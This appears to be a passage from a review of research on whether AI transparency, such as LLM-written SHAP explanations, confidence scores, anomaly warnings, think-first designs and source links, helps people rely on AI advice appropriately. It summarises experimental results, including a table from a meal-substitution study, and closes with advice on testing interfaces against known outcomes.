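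*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could make SHAP values more useful by putting them into words. The explanations described forecasts of a household's electricity use and came from a method that had scored well for clarity and plausibility in earlier work. The explanations did not improve accuracy in any of five tasks. In one task, judges estimated the size of each forecast's error. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the forecasting model's past performance, and 39.2% when they also had the written explanation.

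Written explanations also made the judges, which were language models, more confident, but a control test with empty text showed that any extra text had this effect. When the input data were unlike anything the forecasting model had seen before, explanations made the judges less likely to flag its predictions as unreliable. People might react differently, but the result is a good reason to test these explanations on them before use, especially for unusual cases.

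Chatbot users can do more than accept or reject an answer, so researchers need additional measures. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which people marked the step where they thought the model's reasoning went wrong, and researchers measured how often this feedback led the model to correct its answer. Similarly, a loan officer who noticed that a system had used someone else's payment record could point out the error and get a corrected recommendation.

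### Forms of transparency that have improved reliance

A model's confidence is one of the simplest useful things to disclose. Bansal and colleagues found that on beer reviews, people who saw both the model's answer and its confidence did better than either people or the model alone, although the experiment didn't separate the effects of the two. They first had to adjust the confidence to match how often the model was right. The benefit also depended on people and the model making different mistakes. On book reviews, where the model was less helpful on cases people found difficult, people's accuracy rose by only about 2%.

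*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that people's decisions to change their predictions to match a model's depended on both the overall accuracy they were told it had and the accuracy they observed. If a model is less accurate for some people, such as self-employed applicants, a good overall figure could therefore lead users to follow its wrong answers about them.

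Warnings about unusual cases can help people notice mistakes. In the fourth experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, some of the 800 participants saw a message that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model's inflated estimates more than participants without the warning did, and seeing the formula no longer made a clear difference. Such warnings only work if a person or another program recognises the unusual case first.

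Asking people to decide before they see the advice may also help. When participants in the third apartment experiment gave their own estimates first, those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes just as well as those who didn't. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied this approach with 199 people, who were shown a picture of a meal and asked to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient in 75% of cases.

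Some participants saw the system's suggestions and explanations straight away. Others saw them only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

| | No AI | Explanation straight away | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
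| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Making people think first reduced their reliance on wrong advice without improving overall accuracy. Judging by the figures, when the AI was right, people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled out most of the gain. The approach would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might in medicine. Even when made to think first, people did much worse on the cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

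The benefits also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work chose the best replacement meal 11% of the time if they had to think first, compared with 2% if they didn't. For people who enjoy it less, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups got better at finding the right ingredient, so the benefits differed only in the harder part of the task.

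For language models, the most promising forms of transparency give people something to check or a reason to doubt the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that links to sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. Contradictions within an explanation also served as a warning sign. Sources help only if they are relevant and the links work, and a false answer with a reputable-looking source might still convince someone who doesn't open the link.

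Seeing arguments on both sides may help people judge answers they can't check. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, only "dual" explanations, which give arguments for and against the model's answer, made people better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Bansal and colleagues had earlier tried a version of this idea, showing people the evidence for the model's second choice as well as its first when its confidence was low. People followed the low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve, perhaps because people can doubt an answer without finding a better one.

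Letting people question a system could expose what a fixed explanation leaves out. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more law students explore different explanations of the biased bail model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model, but the sample is tiny and the approach depends on people knowing what to ask.

Developers who choose designs by user satisfaction may reject the ones that work best. In the meal experiment, people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A bank would therefore learn more by testing its loan officers on past loans with known outcomes, including some the model got wrong, and checking which version of the screen helps them find the mistakes.
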